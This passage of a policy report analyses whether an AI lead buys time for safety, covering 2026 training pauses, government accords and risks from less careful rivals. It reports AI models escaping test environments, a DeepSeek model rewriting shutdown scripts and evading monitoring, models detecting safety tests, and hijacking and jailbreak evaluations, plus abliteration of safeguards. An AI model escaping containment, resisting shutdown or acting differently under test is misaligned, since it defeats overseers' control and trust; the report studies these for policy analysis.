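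The pause did lead to changes. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported in October that OpenAI had tightened its security and barred internet access during frontier training. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a run's safety before continuing it.

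A lead does not explain these pauses, because Anthropic's Fable 5 had been ahead of OpenAI's public models on Epoch AI's index since June. OpenAI could stop without falling much further behind because the two pauses totaled only about 25 days. At the index's usual rate of 14 points a year, a company that stopped all work for 25 days would fall behind by just under one point, too little for Epoch AI to count as a gap. OpenAI stopped only part of its work, so it probably lost less. The wait for Astra was short too, since Epoch AI published a test of it in early October.

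Anthropic responded similarly to incidents of this kind. In July and August it reviewed more than 141,000 runs of hacking tests and found three in which its models had broken out of test environments run by partners. According to the Chinese report, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze the settings of some training environments and paused non-essential training.

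### Withheld findings in cryptography

In the most recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries at about the same time and told the American government before announcing them publicly. They did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

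The companies see no immediate threat to the public and say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both now plan to finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery is new and valid. According to the Financial Times, the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard widely used in online finance.

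The companies gave up some scientific credit and publicity by withholding the methods. But publishing them would have endangered the companies' own systems and customers, so even a developer with no particular concern for safety would have had good reason to withhold them. By acting together, the companies also avoided the risk that one would withhold the methods while the other published them and took the credit.

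This could become the longest restraint of 2026, because much of the internet may take longer than the two companies to change its cryptography. Neither company has said it will slow development of the models that found the weaknesses. Because the two companies found them independently, a third may find them before everyone else has moved to the new standards.

### Government pressure on the leaders

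If companies will not slow down for long on their own, a government could require them to. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (listed as SpaceX in later announcements) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The accord is the main American attempt so far to influence all the leading developers together.

Gan describes the four layers of protection that each company agreed to:

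- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

On 3 December the White House gave the companies until 31 December 2026 to form their internal teams and hire auditors, and set a deadline of 31 January 2027 for minimum standards for the internal controls, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the standards for the controls being audited are due.

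The first deadline will test whether the companies keep their promises when there is no penalty for breaking them. A harder test will come when an auditor finds a serious problem in a model that its developer wants to keep training. The accord does not require companies to publish audit results or limit how fast they develop AI, so a company could comply fully without ever slowing down. The accord says it may make sense to turn the commitments into law later. That would make the audits compulsory, but each company could still choose its own speed.

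The president does not want a slowdown either. A few days before the signing, Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, and agreed to share information about the dangers of AI. He then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was "leading China by a lot" and meant to stay ahead. Supporters of a lead expect it to give the leader room to be cautious, but Trump gave it as a reason for not slowing down.

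### What prompted restraint, and what it cost

| Case in 2026 | What the company held back | How long | What prompted it | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Public release | About nine weeks | Hacking abilities found in testing | Apparently ahead |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | Attack on Hugging Face, and Astra's test results | Behind Anthropic on public scores |
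| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its strongest models | 11 days | An agent's escape from its test environment | Behind Anthropic on public scores |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, cryptography | Methods and names of algorithms | Since 5 December | Discovery of the weaknesses | Both made the discovery |

The six-month pause that Bostrom and Aschenbrenner imagine is about 13 times as long as OpenAI's longer pause and would have to cover much more of the company's work. The nine-week restriction on Mythos Preview is closer to six months, but Anthropic could keep improving its models during that time.

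In every case, the company acted because it had seen something specific, such as a break-out or a dangerous ability. None of the companies started by working out how far ahead it was and deciding to use some of that time. A lead probably made the Mythos restriction easier, since Anthropic had less reason to fear that a rival would release an equally good model first, but OpenAI paused without a lead.

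The companies that held back made modest sacrifices. Between them, they abandoned a training run, lost some sales, gave away credits and moved about 150 engineers to other work. No company is known to have lost its competitive position because it held back. Most of the measures also served the companies' own interests by protecting their models from distillation, their systems from attack or their reputations from another scandal.

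This record doesn't prove that a company would refuse a longer pause. Anthropic and METR both judged that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, and on that view a months-long pause would have been hard to justify. Companies may also have delayed some work without announcing it. A leader that believed its next model might cause a catastrophe would have a much stronger reason to stop than any company had in 2026.

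A company in the lead would still need to recognise the danger. Incidents have been the most reliable cause of pauses in training, but Kokotajlo worries most about a capable model that hides its goals and so causes no incident until it is too late. In that case, a plan for a long pause near superintelligence would require a company to stop for months without the kind of visible failure that led OpenAI to stop for days.

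## What happens if a rival reaches the same capability with weaker security?

A careful leader makes its own system safer, but this doesn't directly affect the follower's system, which may be just as capable a few months later and much less secure. After that, the leader's care protects other people mainly by having given them time to build defences. This is true whether the leader is a country or a company, though a company's closest follower is usually American.

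The follower can fail in four ways:

- A criminal group or another government steals its model weights.
- It publishes the weights itself.
- Its model has weak safeguards and helps people who want to do harm.
- It loses control of the model, which then pursues goals nobody intended.

### Adding up two developers' risks

Suppose two developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the two chances are independent. The chance that neither causes one is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. If the leader spends its lead on safety and cuts its own risk to 2%, the total is

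1 − (0.98 × 0.9) = 11.8%.

The leader has cut its own risk by four fifths, but the total risk has fallen by less than two fifths. The next table shows other combinations.

| Leader's risk | Follower's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 2% | 10% | 11.8% |
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 5% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 30% | 37% |
| 2% | 30% | 31.4% |

The last two rows complicate the case for a lead, whose supporters usually believe that the follower will take less care. If they are right, it matters more who reaches the capability first, but the leader's own safety work makes less difference to the total.

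The two risks are probably not independent, because if alignment is harder than either developer thinks, both are likely to fail. At one extreme, every flaw that could defeat the leader would also defeat the follower. The total risk is then the follower's 10%, and cutting the leader's risk from 10% to 2% doesn't change it. At the other extreme, the two never fail together, and the same cut lowers the total from 20% to 12%. So the leader's improvement of eight percentage points lowers the total risk by between zero and eight points.

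This problem doesn't arise in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, because only the winner's precautions count in it. That would be realistic if the first very advanced AI let its owner stop anyone else from building one. The total would then be just the leader's 2%, but otherwise it would also include the follower's 10%.

### What the leader can do before the follower arrives

The leader can also use its lead to make the follower's failures less harmful. If defences built during those months halved the follower's chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk in the example would fall from 11.8% to 6.9%. Eliminating the leader's remaining 2% risk would lower the total only to 10%.

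Software is the clearest case of a lead giving defenders time to prepare, and Project Glasswing was an attempt to use that time. Suppose a new model can find a large set of flaws, and maintainers fix 20% of the remaining ones every month (an invented rate). After four months, the average lag Epoch AI found for open-weight models in early 2026, 41% of the flaws would remain. After 11 months, scaling01's estimate of how long China would take to match Mythos Preview, 9% would remain. People also have to install the fixes, which can take much longer than writing them.

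The gap may be shorter than eleven months. In December 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax introduced a model called M4. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, relays the company's account that M4 found and patched many previously unknown serious flaws in open-source code and broke published cryptographic schemes that nobody was known to have broken. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its partners eight months earlier, has the same kind of ability, though this account doesn't establish that M4 is as good.

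Other defences take longer to build. Protecting against engineered diseases requires developing vaccines, stockpiling equipment and screening orders for dangerous genetic material, and a lead of four to eight months leaves little time for any of these.

Pausing also conflicts with preparing the world. If a leader with an eight-month lead pauses for six months before finishing a dangerous model, defenders have two months instead of eight to work with it before the follower finishes its own.

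Suppose the leader is eight months ahead. Every four months of safety work halve the risk from its own system, every four months of preparation halve the risk from the follower's, and both risks start at 10%. Spending all eight months on safety work brings the total risk to about 12%, while spending four months on each brings it to just under 10%. These figures are made up, but the result is fairly general. If the first months of each kind of work reduce risk the most, a leader should not spend its whole lead on making its own system safe.

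Anthropic partly avoided the conflict by letting selected defenders use Mythos Preview before the public could. This works well when a model is dangerous mainly because of what its users might do with it, but it would be reckless if the model itself might deceive the defenders or escape.

### If somebody steals the follower's weights

The leader's security keeps a given level of capability from criminals only until the follower has an equally good model. After that, a thief will target whichever model is easier to steal. The leader normally has a better model by then, which is still worth guarding. But if the leader has paused, a thief who robs the follower gets a model as good as the leader's best.

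Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out the usual scale for this kind of security in a 2024 report for RAND. Each of the scale's five levels describes the attackers that a developer could probably keep out.

| Security level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
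| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Each level covers many kinds of attack. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 kinds in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*.

Developers' current security levels are "not publicly stated anywhere", according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, who can only offer a personal estimate. RAND's view that the strictest standard, SL5, is not yet possible suggests that American developers are well short of it. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which tries to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres, dates from May 2026. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national programme to reach SL5, which would probably be unnecessary if any developer were close.

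Nobody appears to have published a similar assessment of Chinese developers. One of the few concrete pieces of evidence is again about M4. MiniMax found that the model could break out of its test environment and attack the company's own infrastructure, so it strengthened its defences. This suggests its security had been weak, but MiniMax did look for the problem and report it.

American developers have also had failures. Anthropic accidentally leaked the existence of Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's models got out of their test environments twice in 2026. Chinese companies have less revenue to spend on security, so they plausibly protect their weights less well than American ones. But this is an assumption, and a plan should not depend on the gap being large.

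The security a follower needs also depends on who is trying to steal its weights. It needs SL5 to stop a determined major power, but SL3 would be enough to stop criminal syndicates. SL3 is far easier to reach, so theft by criminals may be the most preventable of the four failures, provided the follower wants to prevent it.

Thieves could take research methods instead of weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal them and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to steal some methods. But a thief with only the methods still needs a great deal of compute to train a model. Finished weights are much more useful to a criminal group, because it can run them on rented chips.

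### If the follower publishes its weights

If the follower publishes its model's weights, nobody needs to steal them. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* reports that Moonshot AI uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, 11 days after announcing the model. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. That is too large for an ordinary laptop, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could run it.

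Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its safeguards. One method, called abliteration, edits the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. Filters that the developer runs on its own servers don't come with the download. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which otherwise finds much to like about open weights, stresses that the developer also can't take the model back.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. Anthropic's controls on that level of hacking ability therefore protected the public for about 19 weeks, and even perfect controls would not have protected it for longer.

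Publication also increases the number of people who might cause a catastrophe. Suppose the leader's risk is 2% and the follower's is 10%, and the follower's published weights give 20 other groups an independent 1% chance each. The total rises from 11.8% to

1 − (0.98 × 0.9 × 0.99^20) = 28%.

A single theft would do much less damage, because only the thief and perhaps its customers would have the model.

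There are also real arguments for open weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports DeepSeek's view that they speed up academic research, help the economy and let outsiders inspect how a model behaves. Defenders can run an open model on their own computers without sending sensitive data to anyone else, and researchers can use it to build safety tools. Much of the American government's evidence about Chinese models exists because their weights are public. CAISI, for example, tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, fewer people could misuse their models, but outsiders would also know less about them.

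For models like those of 2024, these benefits may well have outweighed the harm. The balance changes when a model can do something the world has not prepared for, because an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw, while defenders have to fix them all.

Chinese developers may be reaching the same conclusion. Anthropic has noticed some of them keeping their best models proprietary. MiniMax held back some of M4's abilities from the general release and offered them only to a limited number of Chinese research institutions. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a risk policy with separate approval for putting a model online and for publishing its weights. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three tiers:

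- **L1:** the model is less capable than the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek may publish it after an ordinary safety assessment.
- **L2:** the model is at least as capable as the strongest open-weight model but has not reached the closed frontier. DeepSeek has to compare its risks with a set of red lines, reduce them, and get approval from an ethics committee.
- **L3:** the model has reached the closed frontier. DeepSeek may publish it only if a written assessment finds a sufficient margin of safety below the red lines.

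DeepSeek gives each model separate ratings for cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It also has to test the model without the filters on its servers, which is the right test for weights that anyone can download. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the highest tier applies whenever a model reaches the global frontier in one of these areas, whatever its overall ranking.

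DeepSeek's tiers depend on what other companies have released. If Moonshot publishes a better hacking model, DeepSeek can publish a more dangerous one and still call it L1. If American companies release something stronger, a DeepSeek model that would have been L3 becomes L2. A growing American lead would therefore loosen DeepSeek's rules, while an American pause would tighten them, since DeepSeek's models would soon reach the paused frontier and count as L3. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numbers and does not promise to publish its full analysis, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company is following the policy.

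The Chinese government has not settled how tightly to control open-weight models. In his July speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads this as a demand for both, with the balance still undecided. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that policy analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post thought tighter rules might be close. Moonshot published K3 a few weeks later, so any tightening had not yet reached the most capable models.

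### If the follower's safeguards are weak

A rival can keep its weights secret and still sell a model that helps with an attack. Someone planning an attack will use whichever capable model refuses least. The leader's safeguards still deter casual misuse and keep its own model from contributing to attacks, but they can't stop someone who is willing to use another developer's model.

The best-known evidence is NIST's September 2025 report, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which describes tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also planted malicious instructions where AI agents would encounter them. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as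 likely as the frontier American ones to follow them, and in the simulation they sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

A difference that large is hard to dismiss, even though the American government had an interest in the result and the Commerce Secretary declared in the same announcement that "American AI dominates". But R1-0528 dates from May 2025 and was much weaker than the best American models, and a weak model that complies with every request may be less dangerous than a strong one that can occasionally be tricked.

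The result for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is less informative. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 that found the model failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic gives no figures, and it competes with Moonshot.

CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 in July 2026 is more recent and gives a more mixed picture:

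- **Malicious hacking requests:** CAISI wrote 30, each with an openly stated harmful purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- **Developing working exploits:** in ten longer tasks without any openly malicious framing, the model never refused.
- **Sensitive biology questions:** it answered fewer than other Chinese models did, but many more than American ones.
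- **Hijacking:** none of 31 public attacks made it obey planted instructions. It held out longer than other open-weight models against attacks designed specifically for it, but not as long as closed American models.

CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers run for the public, but tested GLM-5.2 without any filters that Z.ai may run on its own service. The comparison is fair for judging what an attacker can get, because an attacker can download GLM-5.2 and run it without those filters, but less fair for judging how much effort the companies put into safety. The test also differs from the one that R1-0528 failed, so the two results can't show exactly how much Chinese safeguards have improved.

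K3 did no better than GLM-5.2 on exploits. According to NIST, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop them or from attempting offensive operations. A commentary from CNAS (2026), an American think tank, calls Chinese safeguards "consistently weak". That fits the exploit results but not GLM-5.2's refusals or its resistance to hijacking.

Models are also tested within China. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, to produce the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed the tests itself and was free to publish whatever it found. It judged the model much safer than its predecessor, but attacks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails, the filters around the model, restored between 18 and 47 points, depending on the kind of danger, and made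 the model at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. The model can therefore be fairly safe on DeepSeek's website but quite unsafe when someone else runs the weights without guardrails.

Chinese companies still publish little about their own tests. By Anthropic's 2025 count, 3 of 13 developers had published safety test results, and none of the three covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. SemiAnalysis later reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had results by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026).

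The 3.6% probably makes things look worse than they are. The total is almost a hundred releases per company, so it must include many small models and minor variants that nobody would test in depth, and the companies may have tested others privately. It is harder to excuse that only nine models had results by launch, because testing a model before release lets a company change its mind about releasing it.

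The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-linked institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in 2025. It rated nine as medium risk and only four as lower risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. But the institute anonymized most of the results it reported, so customers can't use them to choose a safer model. Chinese authorities started building a national safety benchmark in July, according to *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026). China's government has more power than America's to make companies act on such tests, if it decides to.

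### If the follower loses control of its model

A rival losing control of its AI is the worst of the four failures for the leader. It can happen without theft or malicious use, even if the rival has excellent security. If an uncontrolled AI could cause a worldwide catastrophe, people in the leading country would be in danger even though the rival had built it.

There is some early evidence about Chinese models, but none of it shows an imminent danger. In Concordia AI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that an October test by a Chinese safety group also found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software and exploit gaps in monitoring. Concordia AI found that the model had only a limited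 ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly for long, so it could not have done much after avoiding shutdown.

Concordia AI also judged the model less dangerous than the best open-weight models in every area tested. It would apparently count as L1 under DeepSeek's new policy, so DeepSeek could publish it without asking the ethics committee. The policy's tiers depend mainly on a model's capabilities, so a weak model that resists being shut down can pass, and the next model may be more capable and still resist.

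The 40% figure could be too high or too low because Concordia AI saw frequent signs in the shutdown tests that the model knew it was being tested. A model that behaves better in tests would resist shutdown more often in real use, but one that treats the test as fiction might resist less. Both Chinese and American models show this awareness. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports scores on one measure of how often models recognise a test and adjust their answers: 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, 39% for Zhipu's GLM 5.1, 60% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and nearly 80%, the highest score, for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus.

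American models have also broken out of their test environments, so the evidence does not show that Chinese models are more likely to get out of control. The better reason to worry about a follower that has just caught up is that it has no lead to give it time for safety work. To stay level, it has to skip however many months of that work the leader has just done, unless the leader shares its methods.

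The leader's care can still help if its safe system can find and contain the follower's unsafe one, which is more likely if the leader's system is stronger. If the leader uses up its whole lead, its system will be only as capable as the one it has to contain, and a system that follows rules may be at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's AI ends up well ahead of DeepCent's misaligned AI, but the conflict still leads to a bargain rather than containment.

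### Which plans fail

The next table matches each failure with the plans that it defeats.

| Failure | Plans that fail | What could still work |
|---|---|---|
| A third party steals the follower's weights | Plans that secure only the leader's weights | Security standards that bind both sides |
| The follower publishes its weights | Plans that rely on the leader controlling access | Defences built during the lead, or an earlier agreement not to publish |
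| The follower's safeguards are weak | Plans that rely on the leader's model refusing harmful requests | Giving defenders access before the follower catches up |
| The follower loses control | Plans in which the leader pauses, makes its own AI safe and continues alone | Preventing the follower from building the system, or slowing both sides |

A company that uses its lead to slow down while its rivals don't is exposed to all four risks. Its lead over its closest rival is about two months, so it can't give defenders much time either. That rival is probably another American company that keeps its model weights private, so publication of the weights is less of a worry at first, but loss of control is as much of a worry as with a Chinese rival.

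The 12 to 24 month lead Anthropic hopes for would help most against misuse. If maintainers fixed 20% of the remaining flaws each month, an invented rate, 7% would be left after a year and less than 1% after two. But even in Anthropic's favourable scenario, China gets equivalent models in 2029 or 2030. Safety talks are the only measure *2028* proposes for getting China to secure those models, keep them closed and keep them under control.

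A government-led plan that includes sabotage can delay all four failures for as long as the sabotage works. The United States could prevent them permanently only by stopping China from ever building the system, which would require a decisive strategic advantage and the willingness to use it.

Of these plans, only an agreement makes the follower more careful rather than just delaying it. The agreement would have to cover theft and publication as well as the pace of development. In *AI 2040*, the two countries do this by keeping their most capable systems in guarded data centres. Even this would not contain weights that somebody had already published. A leader that intends to use up its lead first and negotiate afterwards therefore has to reach a deal before the follower publishes a model too dangerous to release.

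## Does trying to widen the lead make the race more dangerous?

Trying to widen the lead can make the race more dangerous. How dangerous depends mainly on how the United States widens its lead and what China expects it to do with that lead. Protecting American models from theft is unlikely to start a war, but an open attempt to build superintelligence first and dominate everyone else might, because China would have a reason to act before the United States succeeded.

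### The case for a wider lead

A wider lead would leave more time for safety work. If a pause can last about one and a half times as long as the lead, the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for would allow a pause of 18 to 36 months, compared with 6 to 12 months at present.

A wider lead might also help in negotiations. As Marsh points out, if the race is zero-sum, anything that improves how the US would fare without a deal worsens how China would fare, which gives China more reason to want one.

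Supporters also fear that an authoritarian state with a decisive strategic advantage might dominate the world permanently, abolish free elections and entrench its control over the population. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this fear in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against a race. Katzke and Futerman (2025), who also criticize racing in *The Manhattan Trap*, share the concern. They agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian dominance, provided that the United States remained a liberal democracy.

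Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country bent on racing has two priorities: to avoid anything that slows its own AI development, and to slow its competitors. The US government could pursue the second without the first, for example by tightening export controls while requiring American developers to take more care. The objection that racing makes developers careless would then be much weaker, but China might still feel threatened.

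### How a rival might react

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind and leaves both less secure. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence would create an extreme case. They assume, as advocates of a race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival. Their nuclear weapons might no longer protect them once the project succeeded, so they would have to act before it did. They might gamble that a limited attack on data centres or chip factories would not lead to all-out war.

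Better security would help the United States keep its lead by stopping Chinese spies from stealing the project's results, but it would also give China more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. Its rivals could fail to realise what superintelligence means, the project could stay secret, or China could believe that it had a good chance of winning the race. They consider the first inconsistent with the case for racing. They think the second is unlikely because such a large project's energy use and supply chains would reveal it.

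China is least likely to attack if it still thinks it can win the race, but in a race that close the United States would have few months to spare for safety.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect rivals to sabotage a bid for dominance, probably without needing to bomb anything. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack without facing a devastating reply. A rival's response could escalate in five steps:

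1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. Covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants.
4. Physical attacks on the same targets.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a single American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. Satellites could easily spot it, and many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals. Building the data centres underground could take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and bring the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still get in. Data centres have already been attacked in war, as when Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

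If MAIM worked, it would provide time for safety research without anyone having a lead. A country that tried to pull far ahead would expect others to disable its project, so superintelligence would arrive later for everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to agree on what would provoke sabotage, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They oppose a bid for monopoly, but they still want the United States to compete and recommend that it make more of its own AI chips.

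### Would the threat of sabotage keep the peace?

Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack. No similar event marks the moment when an AI project becomes intolerable. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* likewise finds that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence, which include a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

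Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that developers may become much better at stopping cyberattacks and infiltrators. A rival could then threaten only missile strikes, which would make mistakes more dangerous. Better algorithms could also let developers advance without huge data centres, so the standoff would probably be temporary. The standoff also works only if every government involved already believes that its rivals would carry out the threat.

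Another weakness of covert sabotage as a deterrent is that a victim who thinks its training run failed by accident will simply try again. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, regard the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage, because it lets an attacker pass sabotage off as an ordinary failure.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend deterrence against its critics. They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into a permanent advantage. That prediction is plausible and a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it does not show that sabotage would stay limited.

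Opinions on the chance of war differ even more. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and researchers led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, attacks might not stop a large AI programme, and both countries have nuclear weapons. But they think war would become more likely if one country's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself, and that a race would add to the danger of war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

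A simple calculation shows how a wider lead could matter. Suppose that losing its independence would cost China 100, that attacking would cost it 30, and that an attack would certainly stop the American project. China thinks there is a 50% chance that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, and a 50% chance that it would use one to destroy China's independence. Waiting then has an expected cost of

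0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25,

so China waits. If a wider lead raises the first chance to 80%, the expected cost becomes 40 and China attacks. To prevent this, the United States would have to persuade China that the second chance was below 37.5%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a point that Patell and Guest make about reassurance. It doesn't have to be complete. It only has to keep a worried rival below the point where war seems worthwhile.

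A country that may soon be overwhelmingly powerful would find it hard to reassure its rivals, even partially. An aggressive government would gain even more than a restrained one from preventing an attack while it built superintelligence, so it would be willing to make the same sacrifices to appear restrained. A government's promises could also lapse when its leaders or their ambitions changed. Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, such as steady diplomacy and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that American AI systems follow. As a more speculative option, the United States could put assets in escrow and forfeit them if it broke its word. They think such measures might work if China was unsure whether the United States could or would dominate it, but would probably not be enough if China was certain that it could and would.

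### How far ahead is far enough?

A wider lead may not give the United States the advantage that supporters of racing want and rival countries fear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. A country might need AI at level 30 to defeat one with AI at level 15, whereas advocates of racing seem to assume that at some point a country one level ahead could defeat any other.

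How many months that requires depends on the pace of progress. If AI advances one level a month, an eight-month lead is only eight levels. If automated research doubles the pace, the same lead is 16 levels, which is just enough. At ten times the original pace, it is 80. A lead of months is therefore unlikely to be decisive while progress is steady, but it could be if progress accelerates as much as many advocates of racing expect.

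Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would also make the developer more likely to lose control of its AI. In that case no country would have the advantage. Theft or sabotage could shrink the gap too.

Better AI also does not translate directly into military power. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superiority. A country might be able to cripple a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon but still be deterred from invading by the rival's nuclear weapons. A monopoly on power would require overcoming those weapons too, perhaps by finding every submarine and mobile launcher or shooting down every missile. If a rival had 500 warheads and the attacker destroyed 99% of them, the remaining five could devastate several cities. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) note that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, which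 makes them hard to disable by hacking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a view that military strength depends mainly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take factories and time to produce.

These doubts lower the value of a wider lead more than they lower the danger, because China would act on what it believed even if a decisive advantage was impossible. China may also not distinguish American companies from the American state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American power after the company's AlphaGo system became superhuman at the board game Go.

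### Who controls the leader's AI?

A lead large enough to protect the United States from its rivals might also free a small group of Americans from constraints at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that whoever controlled superintelligence, whether a company, the head of a project or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, making a coup far more likely to succeed.

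One safeguard would be an AI system that put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as a soldier should refuse an illegal command. But choosing those principles and making the system follow them would take time and public debate, and a hurried, secret project would have little of either.

Rendall and colleagues raise the same danger in reply to Aschenbrenner, who fears that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. They argue that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. They doubt that the Trump administration would use a lead for safety, because it has said it wants "global AI dominance" and has shown little concern for alignment. The September accord is some evidence of concern, but it includes no request for companies to slow down.

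Marsh considers the United States fairly resistant to coups and thinks that much of the danger comes from company leaders acting in secret, so more expertise in government could reduce the risk as well as add to it. Marsh proposes a joint committee of Congress with the power to summon company leaders and obtain confidential information. Congress includes people with many different interests and does not change as abruptly as a presidential administration.

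Competition between American companies also keeps power divided. Merging the main projects, as in *AI 2027* and the government-led plan, would let the US use its lead but would end that competition. Regulation that slowed every company while keeping them separate would be safer in this respect.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having but reject the idea of a race. They argue that AI competition has no finish line, so the only lasting victory would be to disable China permanently, by conquest, destruction or a threat of annihilation. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* similarly describes the contest as a marathon to spread the use of AI, rather than a sprint to build a particular system.

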